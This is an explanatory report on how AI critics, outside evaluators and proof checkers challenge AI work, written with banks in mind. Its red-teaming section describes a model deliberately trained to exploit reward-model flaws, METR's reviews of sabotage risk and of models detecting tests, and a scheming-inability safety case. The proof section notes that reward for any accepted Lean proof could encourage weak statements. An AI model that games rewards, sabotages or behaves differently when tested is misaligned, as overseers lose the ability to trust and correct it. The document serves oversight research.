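Raters preferred critiques written jointly by contractors and CriticGPT to those of unaided contractors 60 percent of the time. Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own. They seem to have mostly filtered its comments, which removes false criticisms but does little about flaws that CriticGPT missed.

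CriticGPT also found problems outside code. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, and people then reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem. They agreed in 24 percent of these cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and unaided raters might also have marked down more than 6 percent of those.

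In a harder test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was right, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had made many attempts at each problem, while the critic made only one attempt at critiquing each solution. This test deserves a lot of weight because it measured whether people's final judgements were right instead of which critique they preferred.

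### Critics in scientific peer review

Much of the newer evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
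|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms roughly twice as often as the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more important. The last column probably makes the AI reviewers look better than they are, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers could also list small corrections.

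This study compared people and AI systems working separately, whereas a trial at ICLR, a machine learning conference, gave human reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 percent of the reviewers who received feedback changed their reviews. This is good evidence that the feedback influenced reviewers, but the changed reviews were not necessarily more accurate.

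### What false criticism costs

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which point out more real problems but also report more false ones. The researchers did not know which value would be best for training ChatGPT.

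The best setting for a critique model depends on how much time the reviewer has. Suppose 1,000 credit memos contain 100 serious flaws, and a loan officer needs six minutes to check each criticism. At a cautious setting, the model finds 60 flaws and raises 100 false criticisms, which together take 16 hours to check. At an aggressive setting, it finds 80 flaws and raises 700 false criticisms, which take 78 hours. The loan officer spends an average of 16 minutes per flaw at the cautious setting, but about three hours for each of the 20 additional flaws found at the aggressive one.

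If the officer has only 20 hours, the aggressive setting also leads to fewer flaws being found. The officer can check 200 criticisms in that time, enough to get through the whole cautious list and find all 60 flaws on it. On the aggressive list, 200 criticisms picked at random would include only about 20 real flaws. Ranking the list would help. When OpenAI prioritised the answers whose critiques had the highest reward scores, people were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer invented ones.

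False criticism can also turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that its trainers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after seeing a bug the critique model had invented. A loan officer might likewise reject a sound application because of a convincing but false objection.

Newer critics give reviewers many comments to read. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI reviewers. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors and made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper. Without reasoning, it caught 66 and made 704 comments. Many of the comments that didn't identify a planted error may have been right, since the papers had flaws of their own, but Litvak did not measure how many were false.

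Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false criticism. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10 percent on the clean copies, with objections to the mathematics the main source. The low rate is encouraging, but AI judges decided whether many of the objections were false. If those judges share the reviewers' mistakes, the true rate is higher.

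### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced 33 percent agreement. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

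Checking is less reliable when the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it scored less accurate models too highly because it marked any wrong answer that matched its own as correct.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that nine AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, they also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Most of these models are now old, but if the trend has continued, the mistakes of today's critics are even more alike.

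The 60 percent figure describes which wrong answer two models choose when both fail. How often both fail on the same item matters more to a bank. The correlation between their errors, r, measures this. It is 0 if one model's failures are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same items.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between nine models from seven developers as they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different developers. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the average rose to 0.46.

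A standard formula converts this correlation, r, into a number of independent votes. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)r) votes, so nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be equivalent to about four to six votes. However, the study treated the majority human answer as correct, so it did not count mistakes that most people share, and people may look more independent than they are.

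Choosing a critic from another developer may help a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that check product data for online shops, found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

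### AI reviewers resemble one another

The peer review studies show a similar pattern in open-ended criticism. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared the points that different reviewers made about the same paper. Two AI reviewers overlapped 21 percent of the time and two human reviewers only 3 percent. Length probably explains part of this gap, because human reviews contained about twice as many points, which makes a match between any two points less likely. Overlap is not always bad, since two competent reviewers should both notice a serious flaw.

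AI reviewers overlapped much less with people than with each other. One AI reviewer raised 27 percent of the points a given human had made, about the same as the 26 percent raised by a second human. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI system therefore reduced diversity only slightly, but an all-AI panel would probably be much less diverse.

Baumann and colleagues found the same tendency in reviews for ICLR 2026. In a test on 60 papers, AI reviews of the same paper were 8.7 percent more similar in wording and content than human reviews. A shared writing style could explain some of that similarity, but it could not explain why the AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores.

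AI reviewers also gave papers higher scores after a language model rewrote them without improving the science. If a bank's assistant and critic are both language models, the critic may likewise be lenient towards a memo just because of its style.

### What a second challenger adds

The cost of correlation is easy to calculate. Suppose two challengers each miss a share m of all flaws. Count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. Each challenger's results then have a mean of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The covariance is the share that both miss minus m², and r is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives

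share missed by both = m² + r·m(1 − m).

If each challenger misses 30 percent, the results are as follows.

| Correlation r | Flaws that both miss | Share of the first challenger's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.39 | 17.2% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The second row uses Kohli's average correlation, which is only a rough guide because it comes from classifying sentences, not looking for flaws. At that correlation, the second challenger still catches 43 percent of the flaws the first one missed, which may well justify its cost. But a bank that assumed independence would expect 9 percent of flaws to get past both challengers, when the true figure is almost twice that.

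The assumption that challengers miss errors independently is off by much more when there are more challengers. Each of Litvak's 11 AI reviewers missed between 29 and 70 percent of the planted errors. If their misses had been independent, about 1 error in 6,500 would have escaped all of them, but 7 of the 100 errors did, all of them omissions. Pooling the reviews still helped a great deal, since the reviewers together caught 93 errors and the best one alone caught 71. But they made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers, which someone would have to sort through.

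Independence also has to be weighed against competence. If two challengers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the flaws, and their misses have correlation r, the share missed by both is m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). Suppose the first misses 30 percent, the second misses 10 percent, and the correlation is 0.39. The share missed by both is then 8.4 percent, compared with 9 percent if the second were independent but missed 30 percent.

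### What a bank should ask of an AI challenger

Before counting a vendor's critic as independent, the bank should test it on the bank's own memos to see how many flaws it catches that existing reviewers miss. The vendor's assurance that the critic runs on a different company's model is not enough.

Suppose the bank collects 200 memos with known flaws. Its existing reviewer and the new critic each miss the flaws in 60 memos, and 40 of those memos are the same. If their misses were independent, they would share about 18. The correlation between their misses is 0.52, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.39 to 0.65, and the critic catches 20 of the reviewer's 60 misses. The bank can then decide whether those 20 catches are worth the time its officers would spend on the critic's false criticisms. It should count those false criticisms at the setting it plans to use.

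As in tests of human reviewers, the 200 flaws should include the assistant's own mistakes as well as planted ones. The bank should also break down the results by type of flaw, because a moderate overall correlation could hide that both challengers miss nearly every omission.

A bank can probably make a critic more independent by giving it evidence that the assistant did not use. Zubeldia and colleagues built an AI reviewer that had to fetch and read the papers an article cites. On astrophysics papers, it caught 47 percent of the planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27 percent. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, apparently because the other models had already been trained on that literature. A private company's loan file is not in any model's training data, so a bank's critic should read the whole file, preferably before it reads the memo.

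The bank should repeat the test whenever a vendor updates either model, because an update that makes both more accurate may also make their remaining mistakes more alike. If the bank can afford only two challengers, one person and one AI system are probably better than two AI systems, as long as the person reads the file before seeing the critic's list.

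## Red-team and outside review at AI developers

A bank that rents a language model can test the model's answers, but it can't question the people who trained it. The developer's own staff can, and so can outsiders whom the developer lets in. Effective challenge requires competence, independence and influence. These reviewers tend to be competent, but the developer usually decides what they see and what happens to their findings, which can limit their independence and influence.

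A red team searches for failures by acting as an attacker. It might, for example, try to make a chatbot reveal a customer's account balance. If it succeeds, the developer knows that the failure is possible, but an unsuccessful attempt shows only that this team found nothing with the skills and time it had.

Other reviewers read the developer's written argument that a model is safe enough to use, and ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion and what the developer has overlooked. This is closer to effective challenge than red-teaming is, because it covers a model's assumptions and limits as well as its failures. Suppose a developer argues that a chatbot is safe because employees read a sample of its conversations. A red team would try to produce a harmful conversation, while a reviewer of the argument would ask how big the sample is, who reads it and whether those people can have the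 chatbot switched off.

### A hidden objective planted on purpose

Red teams seldom know how many failures they have missed. Anthropic avoided this problem in one exercise by deliberately planting a fault in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the exercise. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. The model ended up doing whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things that the second stage of training had not rewarded.

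Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour and its cause, knowing nothing about the objective or the training. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find the objective.

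The result is discouraging for most banks, which are in the fourth team's position, but it is weak evidence about the effect of access. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail would be the one with the least access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the exercise can't show which mattered more. Every team also examined the same altered model, so the exercise didn't measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in an ordinary one.

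METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised a different doubt in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers were not surprised that auditors caught behaviour this broad, common and easy to trigger, especially since the auditors had access to the training data. They thought the exercise revealed little about whether Anthropic would catch rarer or subtler faults. The same doubt applies to tests that use errors planted in credit memos.

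### METR's first review of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run. It argued that the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

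METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and assessed a final version dated 26 October. It read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and sample data from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, including that nobody had trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless.

METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR interviewed only one employee before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview is only slightly better than no check.

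The checklist led to one important correction. If a developer rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the reasoning becomes less trustworthy as evidence. Anthropic first indicated that the amount of such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. No one could have discovered this by reading the model's answers. A bank's validators would need the same information from the developer to decide how much weight to give the reasoning in a credit memo.

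METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests and monitoring would reveal misaligned goals. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9, some of them new. The drop is evidence that Anthropic responded to criticism, although the counts depend on how finely the reviewers divide their objections.

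### The two reviews of 2026

The next review was faster. Anthropic shared its report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages omitted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

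METR had two main disagreements with Anthropic this time. Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested, and METR thought Anthropic had not studied this enough. It also wanted better evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. After the revisions, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but some of its confidence came from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

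Bank supervisors distrusted this kind of reason in 2011. A few uneventful weeks are good evidence against a failure that would happen every day, but much weaker evidence against one that might happen once in several years.

The third review, from May 2026, was the most critical. It assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

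METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support the conclusion. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so all 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they thought the chance was 40 percent or close to zero. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to help decide whether the model had crossed a risk threshold.

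Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the procedure would be a problem because an employee who misread the question got a chance to correct a worrying answer but not a reassuring one. Errors that lowered JPMorgan's value-at-risk similarly escaped scrutiny.

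METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. This is a good example of what a competent reviewer adds, because someone who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have passed the report.

### A safety case that outsiders reviewed from a distance

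Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that an AI system working secretly against its developer could cause severe harm only if it had both a top human level of stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation. It also reported that tests indicated Gemini lacked at least one of these. It would follow that Gemini could not cause severe harm in this way.

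Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument without being invited to look inside the company. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

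Many of the reviewers' concerns are about scope. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers had to adopt their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that employees might connect to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything or had written it purely as research.

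The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to the first premise, which rested on the idea that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They found two accidents that caused severe harm without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

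CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severity. Both cases were mistakes, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. But they do show that ordinary oversight can let through a single very damaging change, which is enough to make the premise doubtful.

Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use.

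The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the developer's natural wish to confirm that it was safe. They also held the safety case to the standard for a real deployment decision, so some of their complaints about missing documents are too harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. They accept that the gaps reflect the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

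Because of the lack of contact with DeepMind, the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information the company may already have had, such as how the system could cause harm and what it consisted of. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case early, asked for the missing material and continued from there. Instead, they wrote one response to a finished document and had no power over any decision.

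### Access, payment, independence and influence

| | Auditing exercise | METR's reviews, 2025 to May 2026 | Review of DeepMind's safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Weights and training data for three teams, messages only for one | Unredacted reports, some internal material, answers to questions | Published documents and one clarification |
| Payment | Anthropic ran the exercise itself | METR's first two reviews do not state who paid | Acknowledgements mention no funding from DeepMind |
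| Independence | Teams did not know the answer, but the company set the task | Separate organisation under a nondisclosure agreement | Separate organisations that chose their own methods |
| Influence | None sought over a released model | Anthropic revised its reports | None |

In these cases, the reviewers with the most freedom had the least access. METR learned things that Barrett and colleagues could not have learned, but it had to accept conditions. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication in all three cases, and in the two 2026 reviews it also had a general right to veto publication. It did not use the veto, and its only redaction led METR to reword one minor issue. An unused veto can still matter, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid one. METR wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future.

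The 2011 test of influence is whether a review changes a model or its use, but METR's reviews mostly led Anthropic to change what it wrote about its models. They came closest to changing the models when METR advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models. All three reviews covered models that customers were already using, so METR could not have delayed their release even if it had found a critical problem.

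Outside review does not happen automatically either. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers offered outsiders more access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's. The company was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says evaluators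 should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic and that the company had given up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to remove sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

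That right soon became important. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR had described the redactions in the 2025 pilot as relatively small.

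Readers of the November assessment therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more than readers of the pilot review did. This is hard to avoid, because evaluators with deeper access see more information that a company may have legitimate reasons to keep secret. This reliance makes the evaluators' independence more important, and critics doubt that METR is independent enough.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at AI companies, as METR has disclosed, and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its federal supervisor, and so Amodei's comparison fails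 on the most important point. The point about ties is a fair warning, but METR's May review called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which is some evidence that the reviewers weren't trying to please the company.

OpenAI took a smaller step on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

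METR had also tried reviewing several companies at once, in a pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating companies could not block the report's publication. METR considered this a meaningful improvement but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Proposals for professional auditing

These arrangements all depend on what each developer agrees to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing them with a profession that has common standards, as financial auditing does. Auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and would examine the whole company as well as its models.

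Their proposal has four levels of assurance. The first is current best practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced AI. At the second, which the leading developers should reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's own statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's first review was far from that level, because METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models.

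Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies in the United States.

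They also think an audit should lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. That would help banks whose suppliers often update their models.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, support independent evaluation but think it is developing in the wrong direction. Developers still largely control what evaluators test, who pays them and what becomes public, and embedding evaluators in the companies could make this control seem normal. Kalkar and colleagues also object to the focus on catastrophic risks and on the models themselves. They want evaluators to examine particular uses as well. They also want each finding to apply only to the version and use examined.

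The second objection matters more for a bank. Even an excellent audit of Anthropic or OpenAI would not establish whether a credit memo assistant overlooks pending lawsuits, because that depends on the bank's own software, instructions and loan files. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose evaluating every use, which would be far too expensive. In their example, a model may need an independent evaluation when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts e-mails.

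Both papers have authors from organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, so those authors have some interest in the field's growth. Outsiders should probably look hardest at the papers' claims about how much auditing is necessary, though this interest is no reason to dismiss the arguments.

Kalkar and colleagues report that, starting in 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers of advanced AI to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risk. California will certify evaluators but won't require anyone to use them. A bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

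### The White House deadlines of December 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted earlier deadlines. The accord they signed with the White House in September contained commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date they will announce how they plan to introduce internal controls, such as those that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

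The board committees could give auditors someone to appeal to above the managers who want to release a model, as JPMorgan's board tried to do for its risk staff after 2012. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will also choose their own auditors, an arrangement for which Brundage and colleagues want safeguards. None of the deadlines concerns what a company must do if its auditor objects to a model.

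The timetable is also short. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have one month before the minimum standards are due, whereas Barrett and colleagues needed three months of part-time work to respond once to one published argument.

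## Expert checking of AI-written proofs and research in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 mathematics problems. An expert who needed a week to check each manuscript would take about 15 years to check them all. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day.

This case mainly tests the challengers' competence, and it should favour them. Mathematicians are experts at finding gaps in arguments, and they can judge a proof without knowing how its author found it.

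### Three withdrawals in a day

OpenAI withdrew three preprints because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI announced the withdrawals itself. It does not seem to be public whether outsiders or the company's own checks first found the error.

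OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. A spokesperson said the company tries to fix errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Criticism therefore quickly influenced the manuscripts, but a mathematician who finds an error has no say over the model that made it.

The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, but the error rate is unknown because nobody had checked most of the others by then. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up. A manuscript that depends on others is also exposed to their errors. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof that relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 5 percent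 chance of a fatal error, the final proof would have a 14 percent chance of failing (1 − 0.95³).

金融界 reports that an association of mathematicians formed to protect the field from AI objected that mathematicians had not asked to do this checking, and urged them to stop working with OpenAI. A developer that leaves checking to volunteers can't be sure they will do it.

### How a proof checker works

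About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with computer code for checking at least some of their mathematics, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. As Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains, much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already verified. A check works roughly like this:

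1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
2. The person or AI system writes a proof, which can reuse theorems from the library.
3. Lean translates the proof into elementary logical steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails.

Readers of a Lean proof need to trust only the kernel, the part of Lean that checks the proof, and not whoever wrote it. In the talk *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out that people can also export a proof and check it with independent software. This safeguard is useful because Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through.

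A kernel would normally reject a proof at the step with the wrong sign. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code.

Large proofs can be hard to check even when the code is available. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The reviewer was independent of Anthropic but needed its help to do the check, which ran out of memory on the reviewer's own computer and succeeded only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

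### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Once a kernel has checked the steps, people still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Xena gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version in the post looks right but is false. It allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

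No one could prove that statement in Lean, but Lean would accept a proof that it is false. Someone who read only the label, "FermatsLastTheorem", might then conclude that Fermat was wrong. This kind of mistake is a concern for the October release because Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results.

A formal statement can also be easier to prove than the claim it is meant to express. Suppose a paper claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. The formal version requires that for every number N there are primes p and q above N that are at most 2 apart, but it mistakenly allows p and q to be equal. Anyone can then prove the statement by choosing one prime above N and using it as both p and q. Every step of that proof is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's claim.

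People usually notice a mistake that makes a theorem false, because every attempt to prove it fails. A mistake that weakens the theorem makes it easier to prove, so training that rewards a model for every proof Lean accepts could encourage weak statements.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built six flawed files to test the available safeguards. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. A standard command exposed two of the files by listing the unproved assumptions they relied on. A third bypassed Lean's kernel, which caught the error when Sonny replayed the proof. The other three passed every automated check, including a check by a separately written kernel, and only reading their statements and definitions revealed the flaws.

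### How much there is to read

Reading a theorem's formal statement can take minutes or be nearly impossible. One 199-page manuscript from October proves a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement takes only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. An expert who confirms that those nine lines state the theorem correctly can know it is true without reading the proof.

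At the other extreme, the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library. When the Xena post was written, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and considered the existence of a proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that no faulty definition makes the theorem false, but weaker evidence that none makes it too easy to prove.

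Experts in formal proof worry about building on such libraries in a hurry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

Later checking of the October release found that the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems, or 13 percent, did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main formal theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but someone who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

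Within two hours of that post, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested on Mastodon that another paper had the same problem. Volunteers can check work quickly, but their coverage is patchy. More than a month after the release, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, although Xena gives no reason to expect failures.

Checking that Lean code represents the intended mathematics can be laborious. When OpenAI announced a counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture in August, J. L. Nielsen traced 37,000 lines of Lean code back to the mathematical objects they were meant to represent. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* that Nielsen objected that one of the two groups in the counterexample did not meet the conjecture's conditions. This is one researcher's objection, published within a day, so it needs careful checking too. The same article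 cites an audit of five common sets of Lean test problems, which produced 4,833 findings, including theorems that were true only because they were empty.

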